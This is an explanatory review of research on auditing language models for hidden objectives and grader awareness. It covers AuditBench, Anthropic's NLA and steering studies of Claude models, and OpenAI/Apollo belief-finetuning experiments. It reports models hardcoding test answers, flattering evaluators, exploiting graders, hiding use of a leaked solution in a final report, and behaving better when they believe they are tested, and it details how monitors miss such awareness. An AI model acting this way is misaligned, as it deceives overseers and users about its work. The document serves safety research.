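The copy is a single model, so a tool may do well on it by luck. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, in four versions each, to make the 56 models. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess. One version in each pair got weaker training, in which it imitated evasive replies, and the other got stronger training with KTO, which also penalises replies that confess.

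An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigates each target 16 times with each tool. It ends every investigation with ten guesses and succeeds if any of them matches the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because the agent can succeed with nine wrong guesses and doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
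|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. None of these tools requires access to the model's internals. They helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 different prompts at a time and returned all the results. On its own, the agent never called text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it.

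Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, with some exceptions. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In one version of these models, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts using either text completion or prefilling with the helper.

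The agent sometimes failed to use good evidence from the autoencoder. Another set of models passed impossible programming tests by hardcoding the expected outputs. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong hint of this behavior, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it isn't limited to white-box tools. Summaries of earlier conversations plainly described one model's steadily rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A more capable investigator might do better with the same evidence, so the low scores for autoencoders partly reflect the limits of Haiku 4.5 as the agent.

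Audit results also depend on how well the tool was built. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty made the audits less successful because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version that derives the honesty direction from different examples and applies it differently. On the models trained on documents, this version raised the agent's success rate to between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% with no steering. Given improvements this large, it seems too early to conclude that black-box tools are better in principle.

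In their own comparison on AuditBench, Shenoy and colleagues report that introspection adapters had the highest success rate, at 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures aren't comparable with the 58.0% in the table because the benchmark has changed between versions.

A failed audit can also mean that the model shows its planted behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3 14B. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the original Qwen. The main AuditBench results use the Llama models, which all show their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama, so this problem may be smaller there.

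### Praise for the right people

Most of the AuditBench behaviours have nothing to do with evaluators, but one depends on who the evaluator is. Models with "contextual optimism" give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, even on flawed plans, and behave normally with everyone else.

The agent rarely found this through chat alone, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it used user sampling with the helper model, it found this in 15 of 16 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another. When the target had to write messages from imaginary users, many of these users said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to present itself as a researcher from various AI companies, and it saw that the feedback differed between them.

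The sparse autoencoder and two similar white-box tools may have failed because they read the target's activations on a fixed set of 50 general questions. If none of the questions came from an Anthropic researcher, the relevant representation may never have been active. The original reward-model-sycophantic model was easier to audit this way, since its feature for reward-model biases was active in every chat. An auditor looking for behaviour that depends on the judge would do better to submit the same plan under several identities and compare the activations.

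A change in feedback would show that the model uses information about who is asking, at the researcher's expense, but not that it represents what Anthropic's researchers want or would approve of. It could be following a simple rule, such as praising anyone who mentions Anthropic. An auditor could test this by telling the model that a particular Anthropic researcher values harsh criticism. A model trying to please the researcher should become harsher, while one following the rule should keep praising.

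Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two difficult cases, a model with this behaviour and one that hardcoded test cases. Neither model described its behaviour under direct questioning. With an adapter trained on the ordinary Llama, they described it in 22% and 26% of their answers. The researchers then trained a new adapter on variants of each flawed model, so that the flaw was present from the start and the adapter never learned to report it. The rates fell to 8% and 10%. A developer would face this second situation without a clean earlier version of the model, as would anyone auditing a flaw that had developed gradually throughout training.

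### Planted objectives leave unusual traces

All of these models were finetuned in a short, concentrated way, which may have made them easier to interpret. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts, subtracted the original's activations from the finetuned model's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the finetuning, yet the average difference often revealed its subject. One model had acquired a preference for cats after being trained only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers steered it with its average difference and asked for a joke about a barista, it wrote about a cozy cat coffee.

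An agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models, using at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, using up to 50 exchanges with each. The advantage was largest for details. The agent with access to the differences scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so on 1%.

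Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, even at the start of a text about something else. To check this, they replaced the finetuned model's activations along the difference vector with the original model's. This worsened predictions on the finetuning texts in all three models tested and improved predictions on ordinary web text in two, as expected if the constant signal had been making those predictions worse. The third model's result was harder to interpret because any replacement of its activations with the original's disrupted it.

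Ordinary chat training, which covers a huge range of subjects, left little or no readable trace. This is a serious problem for generalising from planted objectives. The copy's focus on "AI" on random web pages looks like the same effect, and a model that had learned to please its raters through ordinary training might show no similar trace.

One response is to train the planted models less narrowly. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the traces shrank, and once there was as much unrelated text as finetuning text, their agents could no longer reliably name the subject. The models also learned the planted facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. Diff Mining works better than the older method on these diluted models. Kocher and colleagues tested it with up to twice as much unrelated text as finetuning text, and it found more relevant tokens at every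 ratio.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against adding chat data indiscriminately, because it can make a model worse at conversation and its reasoning less natural. They recommend DPO over imitation, and then averaging the finetuned weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_finetuned

with q between 0 and 1. A smaller q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the planted behaviour. They also found that damage from training can make a model harder to read. Across 19 small models with planted quirks, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were the ones whose quirks showed up best in the logit lens, a tool that translates a middle layer's activations into likely next words. The rank correlation was 0.76. A badly made test model can therefore flatter one tool and handicap another.

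AuditBench gives some idea of how auditing tools perform on harder targets. Averaged across tools, 51.3% of attempts succeeded on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession. On models trained on example conversations with the stronger training against confession, 22.2% succeeded, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Half of those example conversations were ordinary, so these models also had more diluted training on the planted objectives. The stronger training against confession doesn't explain the difference by itself, because text completion with the helper model still succeeded 82.6% of the time on document-trained models that had it.

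If overfitting to a shared subject makes planted objectives readable, training on human ratings might leave a different kind of trace. The prompts cover thousands of subjects, and about the only thing the preferred answers have in common is that raters liked them. A constant representation of "what raters like" would correspond to the baking model's constant representation of baking. The chat-trained models that Minder and colleagues examined showed no obvious sign of one, but their method relies on finding words connected with a subject, and it's not clear which words would indicate a wish to be liked.

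## Grader awareness in the activations of Claude models

Anthropic has also looked for representations of the evaluator in models that were not deliberately given this flaw. It reports the results in system cards, which accompany its models and describe how it tested them. It searches for "grader awareness", meaning signs that a model is considering the person or system that will score its work. For this it mostly uses natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text. This makes it easier to know which words to look for, because a description can mention a grader directly.

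### Unwritten reasoning in Opus 4.8

Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, sometimes reasons about graders openly. In a test of dangerous biological capabilities, a version of the model without its usual safety training had to trade off two requirements. Anthropic found that in one transcript it favoured the requirement that was easier to check, on the grounds that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. The company also reviewed the model's written reasoning from reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model was guessing what would please a grader, and its guesses strayed from what the task was meant to achieve. (An episode is one attempt at a training task.)

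To find reasoning that the model doesn't write down, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the model's reinforcement learning. It recorded activations at 50 random tokens from the model's own turns in each episode, and an NLA turned each activation into a short description. A classifier based on Claude judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or a scoring rubric. Anthropic also tracked whether the prompt mentioned grading and whether the model's output did. For episodes that showed grader awareness, another classifier judged whether the awareness was "exploitative", meaning that the model adapted its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the task's intended objective.

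In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions showed grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Exploitative awareness appeared in 0.5% of episodes. Dividing the two figures doesn't give the share of aware episodes that were exploitative, because only the 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts discussed grading. Anthropic says that many of the exploitative cases may be fairly benign, and that the 5% is an average over training and may not apply to the finished model.

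A rate of 5% is low enough for false alarms to matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar method to measure evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), and they marked a whole episode if even one description was flagged. If the same rule applied here, and the NLA and the classifier together raised a false alarm on one description in a thousand, they would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of the 50-description episodes in which the model never considered a grader.

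Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their measure to 50 real coding sessions and flagged two. They treat this 4% rate as an approximate noise floor. But both flagged sessions were conversations about designing evaluations, and the 5% figure for Opus 4.8 excludes episodes whose prompts mention grading. With only 50 sessions, the true rate could also be between about 0.5% and 14%.

The method can also miss grader awareness. If a model represents a grader on 1% of the tokens in an episode, a random sample of 50 tokens will include one of them only about 40% of the time, so Anthropic thinks the 5% could be an underestimate. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the awareness isn't simply an artifact of the NLA, but it doesn't trust the pipeline to produce precise rates.

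Even if the 5% figure is right, Opus 4.8 was not necessarily hiding anything. The model did badly on tests that require it to control its written reasoning, for example by never using a certain keyword, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that it would have trouble concealing its thoughts in that reasoning. A more ordinary explanation than concealment is that activations encode a lot of context that the model doesn't write down, including the likely presence of a grader.

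### Coding environments in the Mythos 5 study

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, contains a more careful study. It also describes a transcript that shows what the researchers were worried about. Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent in a repository whose history of past changes contained the finished reference solution. Nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model's written reasoning recognised the task as a graded one, and the model used the solution while explaining its choice as ordinary engineering. Its final report to the user mentioned neither the solution nor the history. At the token where the model justified its choice, Anthropic reports, the NLA described reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader. (A probe for boredom, of all things, had flagged the transcript.)

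The study covers coding environments, which are sets of training tasks and a way of scoring them. It used a different version of the model from the one that became Mythos 5, and Anthropic warns that the differences could significantly change the results. The researchers first grouped the environments by their risk of "grader hacking", meaning the exploitation of graders that are language models. They judged this risk from the prompts and from what each environment is meant to teach.

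They again read 50 random tokens per episode with an NLA and had a model judge the descriptions for grader awareness. They then gave the flagged descriptions to a Claude judge, along with the text near those tokens and summaries of the transcript and the training environment. This judge decided whether the episode really showed unwritten awareness and, if so, whether it was nominal or exploitative. Awareness is nominal if the model only notes that a grader exists, and exploitative if the model is considering how the grader will interpret its actions.

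Nominal and exploitative awareness were both much more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there. Most of the awareness was nominal, and almost none of it appeared in the model's writing.

This difference between environments is better evidence than the single rate for Opus 4.8, since a tool that produced false references to graders at random would produce them in every environment. But the second judge was given a summary of the environment. If the summary showed that a language model scores the agent's conduct, the judge might have been more likely to classify an ambiguous description as exploitative. Repeating the classification without the summary would show how much it affected the judge's classifications.

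Anthropic made a separate check that didn't rely on the descriptions. It took the activation at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and compared it with the activations at the end of five longer versions. These added that the code was part of a training episode, that it would be graded on correctness, on style, or on style by a language model judge, or that the assistant was using a style that explicitly exploits such a judge. Each difference gave a contrastive-pair vector v. The researchers then took the same 50 tokens per episode and calculated

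cos(h − h̄, v)

where h is the activation at a token and h̄ is the average of all the activations they had collected. Subtracting the average removes whatever the activations have in common, so the score measures how far a token leans towards grading compared with the others.

The probe scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, they were higher for episodes that the NLA method had marked as aware. This makes it unlikely that the whole pattern is an artifact of the NLA method. The probes could still be responding to wording, because a prompt full of requirements about style and conduct resembles the sentences that define the vectors. A text-only classifier, like the one Duszenko used for sycophancy, would help rule this out.

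The two tools may also pick out different episodes even when their group averages agree. Anthropic compared NLAs, probes and direct questions to Mythos 5 as measures of evaluation awareness across many audit transcripts, and found positive but small correlations between them. The company suggests that each method may capture a different aspect of the awareness, or that some of them may be noisy or flawed.

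Anthropic tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders but couldn't, either because the autoencoders had no suitable features or because its way of interpreting features wasn't good enough. It attributes the failure to the complexity of the concept, which combines several simpler ones. With Opus 4.8, however, features for cheating and evaluation awareness had led Anthropic to transcripts where the model framed a decision in terms of what a grader was looking for. An autoencoder's features can therefore lead an auditor to relevant transcripts even if none of them represents the concept the auditor is looking for.

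### Growth over training

Anthropic also ran the measurements on snapshots of the model from different points in training. In the high-risk environments, both nominal and exploitative awareness rose during training, and the rise was clearer for nominal awareness. A third measure also rose. It used a monitor that read the model's written reasoning, rather than its activations, and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that don't exist in the task. Such references may mean that the model is guessing at what a grader wants.

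The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did, but it showed the same trend, which is useful evidence because the monitor can't share the NLA's errors. Anthropic concludes that its training encourages grader awareness in these environments. This is plausible, since pretraining alone would give the model knowledge of graders but wouldn't make it use that knowledge more and more often.

A model may become aware of its grader more often without depending on that awareness more. Removing the awareness from each snapshot could test whether the dependence grows. Højmark and colleagues have measured such dependence in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 by changing the model's beliefs instead of its activations.

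### What separates nominal from exploitative

The split between nominal and exploitative awareness is useful for sorting thousands of transcripts, but it does not show whether a model merely carries information about its grader or exploits it.

Part of the difficulty is that the definition changed between models. For Opus 4.8, awareness counted as exploitative if the model was gaming the grader rather than pursuing the intended objective, whereas for Mythos 5 it was enough that the model explicitly considered how the grader would interpret its actions. A programmer who adds a comment so that a reviewer won't misread the code is doing the same, and the comment may be a good one. The broader definition would therefore include both a model that treats the grader's taste as a clue to what users want and one that would satisfy the grader at users' expense.

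The evidence is also weakest on specific details, which the split depends on most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often NLA descriptions are wrong by checking their claims about the text the model was reading. For instance, one description said that a passage on Korean historical records referred to a particular royal chronicle, which the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. False claims stayed about as common throughout the NLA's training, so more training of the same kind probably won't get rid of them.

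The claim "The model is wording this to satisfy the grader" is probably less reliable than "There is a grader", because it specifies a purpose, whereas the presence of a grader is closer to a theme. Recurrence is hard to check with 50 tokens scattered over a long episode, because few of them will be neighbours. An auditor could read the tokens surrounding each exploitative description and keep only the episodes where the same purpose recurs.

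Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text by reading it, but nobody can look up a model's purpose that way. In one transcript from the Mythos 5 card, the model abandoned a search after a single attempt. The NLA described the model as running out of tokens, although a counter in the conversation showed 2.43 million left. The description could be an invention or an accurate report of a mistaken belief. Anthropic leans towards the mistaken belief, which would explain why the model stopped.

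Anthropic interprets another NLA description more cautiously. In a role-played session, Mythos 5 calmly declined to agree to retraining and disavowed sabotage, while the NLA described it as "weighing sabotage". Anthropic warns against taking this as the model's real stance, because the conversation was about autonomy and retraining, and an NLA may pick up such associations even if the model hasn't adopted them. A coding task scored by a language model also has many associations with pleasing a judge, so an NLA description in exploitative terms deserves the same caution.

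The half of the NLA that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study, so it already contains information about how developers train coding agents. That information might also lead it to add a grader to its description of an activation that only encodes "difficult programming exercise". The low rates in Anthropic's transcripts of real coding work are evidence against this happening generally, but it could still happen with tasks that look like exercises.

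Steering could test whether the distinction between exploitative and nominal awareness matters for behaviour. If only exploitative awareness affects what the model does, suppressing the representation should change the exploitative episodes much more than the nominal ones. Anthropic did suppress the representation in a random sample from the high-risk environments, but it reported the effects for the two kinds of episode together.

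### Steering away from the grader

For this experiment, Anthropic made three more vectors from the sentence about writing code and longer versions of it. The longer versions described the assistant in a training environment where it "will be graded", in a training episode where it "is exploiting its LLM judge", or in one where it uses a style that explicitly exploits such a judge. The researchers subtracted a multiple of each vector from the activations at every layer, keeping the multiple small enough that it reduced output quality only negligibly. They also made a control vector from two sentences unrelated to grading, "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

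They then counted three habits in what the model wrote to users: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct (which Anthropic calls virtue signaling), and declaring that it was following the user's instructions. Steering against grader awareness made these habits less common and lowered the reward the model earned for its behaviour. The vector aimed most specifically at exploiting a judge lowered the reward the most.

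So the model uses its representation of a grader. It had apparently learned that graders like certain things, and it wrote fewer of them when the representation was weaker. Its solutions changed little, although the researchers quantified only the effects on the three habits and the reward. They saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

The vector with the largest effect may represent a style as well as a judge, because it comes from a sentence about "a style that explicitly exploits an LLM judge". Subtracting it could then remove the mannerisms directly, whether or not the model was considering a grader. The vector for "will be graded" doesn't have this problem, since its sentence doesn't mention a style. Another useful comparison would be a vector for "a style that suits the user". If subtracting it reduced the same mannerisms, they would have more to do with style than with graders.

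In an earlier experiment, Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Opus 4.8 and compared the results with those from several control vectors, including the one about trains. Suppressing the evaluation-awareness vectors made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour over a set of 200 audit scenarios. The controls shifted both measures in the same direction, generally by less, but one reduced mentions of being tested about as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. Another degraded the output so badly that Anthropic left it out of one comparison. That experiment used a strength that measurably damaged the output, which the Mythos 5 study avoided. However, the Mythos 5 study's single control is a weak basis for deciding what counts as an unusual effect.

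It's also unclear whether the habits harm anyone. Flagging a judgment call can help a user who would have decided differently, though announcing that it followed instructions mostly wastes the user's time. Anthropic calls the habits "not even obviously desirable", which seems fair, but nobody had asked the model to leave them out, so the experiment shows that the grader's preferences influenced the model when the user had expressed none.

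To test whether the model would favor the grader over the user, researchers could have the user ask for a plain summary of the changes, with no comments on the agent's conduct, in an environment where the grader rewards such comments. If the model still made the comments, but stopped when the researchers suppressed the grader vector, it would be exploiting its representation of the grader to the user's detriment. The harm would be small in this case, but the same design would work with more serious conflicts, such as a grader that rewards a confident report on a program that doesn't work.

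### Training and deployment

Anthropic gives two reasons to care about grader awareness. First, a model that learns to behave well when it expects a grader may behave less well in real use, when it doesn't expect one. Second, training might teach the model to exploit whatever measure of success it finds.

There is some evidence that behaviour in training may not carry over to other settings. NLA-measured grader awareness was low overall in transcripts of coding work inside the company. So the model's awareness depends on something specific to its training environments, and behaviour that depends on awareness should differ between training and internal coding work.

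In a follow-up experiment, Anthropic made prompts from the training environments look more like real use by rewriting the user's message and adding elements of the software that surrounds the model in deployment. The three habits became less common and the training reward fell, much as they had under steering, but grader awareness, as measured with the NLA, fell only modestly. The researchers conclude that other features of the training prompts also influence the habits.

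Turner's argument about habits would explain the result. Training may have tied the mannerisms partly to the look of a training prompt, without the model having to think of a grader. Editing the prompt would then remove the cue without changing the model's awareness of the grader. This is compatible with the steering result, because a habit can have more than one cause, as putting chocolate in recipes did in the blind-audit model.

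Another possible explanation is the way awareness is measured. If one aware description out of 50 is enough to flag an episode, an episode is likely to be flagged even when few of its tokens show awareness. An episode in which 10% of tokens show awareness has a 99.5% chance of being flagged. If the edits cut that to 3% of tokens, the chance would still be 78%. Awareness would have fallen by more than two thirds, but the share of flagged episodes would have fallen by only about a fifth. Reporting the share of aware tokens instead of aware episodes, as Anthropic does for evaluation awareness, would show whether this happened.

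Anthropic says it has no direct evidence for or against the more serious worry, that grader awareness makes a model generally more likely to exploit its measures of success. It argues that such a tendency should have appeared in its alignment evaluations, unless those evaluations are unrepresentative of real use or the model recognised them as tests. It says that steering the model towards grader awareness and looking for more exploitative behaviour would address the question directly, but it doesn't report having run this experiment.

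### Steering towards an automated grader

Researchers tried something similar on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, and published early results on an online forum. They wrote 270 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model that a script would check its answer, and in the other, that a person would read and rate it. They averaged the differences in activations and added the resulting vector at a single layer while the model was working.

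Steering towards the script made the model more willing to take violent actions in simulated scenarios, and it chose more answers on TruthfulQA that it apparently knew were false. In its reasoning for some of these answers, the model treated the question as trivia in which the expected answer is often the common misconception. On a coding benchmark, the model could cheat by looking up the fix in the repository's later history. It tried this in 6 of 100 attempts when steered towards a human reader, 11 without steering and 15 when steered towards the script. The trend fits the hypothesis, but the counts are small.

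The vector combines a difference in who grades the answer, a script or a person, with a difference in what they grade, correctness or overall quality. Another forum user separated the two and also tested a random vector of the same size. The table gives the results at a fairly high steering strength. The number to the left of each arrow comes from steering towards the human side, and the number to the right comes from steering towards the automated side. For the random vector, the two sides are arbitrary.

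| Vector | Causes a death in a simulated scenario | Leaks secrets in a simulated scenario | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script checking correctness vs person judging quality | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% | 5 → 32 |
| Script vs person only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% | 8 → 30 |
| Correctness vs quality only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% | 11 → 16 |
| Random | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% | 17 → 14 |

The reward-hacking gap measures how much better an answer does under a stated grading rule than on general quality. It gives the clearest result here, since it hardly changes with the random vector and widens greatly when the model is steered towards a script. The leaking result is much harder to interpret, because reversing the sign of a random vector changed the rate from 94% to 48%, nearly as large a difference as the grader vector made.

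This differs slightly from the experiment Anthropic described. Both prompts in each pair announce an evaluation, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of what they share, including the presence of a grader. The forum user found that the resulting vector was perpendicular to one made by merely mentioning grading (cosine 0.00), but had a cosine of 0.54 with a vector that contrasted machines with people and involved no evaluation. The vector may therefore represent machines as much as graders. The original researchers suspect that the model has learned to adopt a harsher character in contexts that resemble automated scoring, and doubt that it reasons much about a grader.

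That would be a different danger from the one Anthropic looked for. A model could switch to a harsher character in certain contexts without representing what its grader rewards, and a script that checks answers gives no reward for causing a death. To test Anthropic's hypothesis, researchers would need to take a model that represents its graders, give it tasks with a loophole, and compare how often it uses the loophole when they add a "will be graded" vector and when they add each of several control vectors.

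### Outside review and later models

Without that experiment, the reassuring view of Mythos 5 depends on the alignment evaluations. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5, argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The report uses the alignment assessment as one of its supporting arguments, and lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

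METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, examined this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples in the report's internal version, they also believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

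The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions. Their doubts matter here because Anthropic argues that it would have noticed if grader awareness had made the model exploitative. That argument depends on the quality of its evaluations, which are less reliable for a model that pays attention to graders and can recognise when it is being evaluated.

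Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave an investigator model interpretability tools and had a judge score each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

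Evaluation awareness and grader awareness only partly overlap. A model can recognise a safety test without representing how anyone will score it, and it can expect a unit test to score its code without suspecting that the task is artificial. The new scale is meant to capture both whether a model has this awareness and whether it uses it, which the nominal and exploitative labels did only loosely. But it still depends on how a judge interprets internal readings, and a judge can link a thought to a choice that the model would have made anyway. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction.

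*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small behavioural experiment that gave models a task with a deliberately tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a coding task that wasn't built as a trap but happened to have exploitable flaws.

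These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. They suggest that Fable 5.2 behaves better when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour, which would make its good results on obvious tests less reassuring. The line may also have worked as an instruction, since a model that reads it could infer that whoever wrote the task wants it done properly, and comply for that reason rather than to score well.

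## Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

Anthropic's steering experiment weakened a model's representation of its grader, but it didn't change what the model believed the grader rewarded, and users wanted nothing that conflicted with it. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model believed its grader rewarded and made this conflict with what users or developers want.

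Their experiment measures behaviour, not activations, but it tests whether a model acts on a belief about its grader when someone else wants the opposite. A probe alone can't establish that. The experiment also produced models with a known preference for pleasing one party, which auditors could use to find out what their probes detect.

The researchers measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. A model that writes code in a certain style out of habit should keep doing so whatever it believes graders reward.

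### Telling the model in the prompt

The easiest way to change what a model believes is to state the new belief in the prompt. The researchers tried this with short Python tasks, adding a note that said, for example, that the grader rewards double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single quotes. They then swapped the two preferences.

This seemed to work at first, because when a model was also instructed to please one party above all others, its code followed that party. Without the instruction, an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 both leaned towards the grader in every version of the prompt. But the method couldn't rank the two checkpoints. With the note in the system prompt, the early one leaned further towards the grader. With the note in the user's message, the late one leaned further towards the grader over users, and the two were about level when the choice was between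 the grader and leadership.

The results for GPT-5.5 were even less stable. With the note in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in the two comparisons. Adding one line that labelled the task "subtle_bug" reversed this preference, leaving gaps of 5 and 9 points against the grader.

The researchers' explanation is that models treat the stated conflict as a test and try to please whoever set it. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 writes that the note might be a trap to see if it will choose a good grade over OpenAI.

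Clear cases of this are rare in the o3 checkpoints, though the late checkpoint reasons more about evaluations in general. It is also worse at following instructions on an unrelated benchmark, which could by itself shrink its gaps. The researchers' reasoning is also somewhat circular, because they distrust the method partly for not showing the rise in reward-seeking they expected.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account on OpenAI's alignment blog, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) say that such tests are "bound to fail" as reliable measurements, which seems too strong. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes an earlier test in which hints about reward in the prompt competed with direct instructions, and the model increasingly favoured the hints as reinforcement learning went on. The reversal in GPT-5.5 is a better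 reason for caution, since a measurement shouldn't change sign because of one odd line.

### One belief is not enough

Højmark and colleagues therefore turned to synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which Anthropic also used to plant the 52 biases in the blind-audit model. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each belief, some 10 million tokens in all. In one document, an engineer reviews a colleague's code and explains that OpenAI's graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python. The documents describe what a party wants but never show an AI acting on it, because the model might imitate the behavior. After this training, the test prompt can be an ordinary coding task with no mention of a conflict.

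Their early experiments taught one preference at a time, and these failed too. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that EU law requires list comprehensions. The model started writing list comprehensions, explaining in its reasoning that leadership cares about complying with EU law and so must want them.

Because of this belief transfer, the models' behaviour changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the change didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please.

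### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To block that inference, the researchers give two parties opposite preferences and finetune two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature f while another party D prefers its opposite, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

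A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. If merely mentioning comprehensions in the documents makes the model write more of them, both copies should show the increase, and the subtraction removes it.

The grader's three rivals are the worldwide community of developers who use AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law. The researchers expected the law to carry little weight and included it as a control. They chose three features that don't affect whether code is correct:

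- list comprehensions or explicit loops
- double or single quotes
- code that catches errors or code that stops when something goes wrong

Differences in percentage points can mislead when a rate is near 0 or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12. For most comparisons the researchers therefore use the gap in log-odds,

Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − logit R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

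where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). They estimate each rate as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k of n answers have the feature, so that a rate of exactly 0 or 100% doesn't produce an infinite value.

### Coding style over the o3 training run

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run in the o3 family that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The results therefore don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets present the code as part of a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the coding style.

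Averaged over all 14, the grader's lead over each of the three rivals grew during training. The gaps between the rivals changed much less. The table gives the estimated probability that the late checkpoint favours the grader more than the early one does.

| Tasks | Grader vs users | Grader vs leadership | Grader vs EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding with a promise to a supervisor | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
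| Coding with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 sets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

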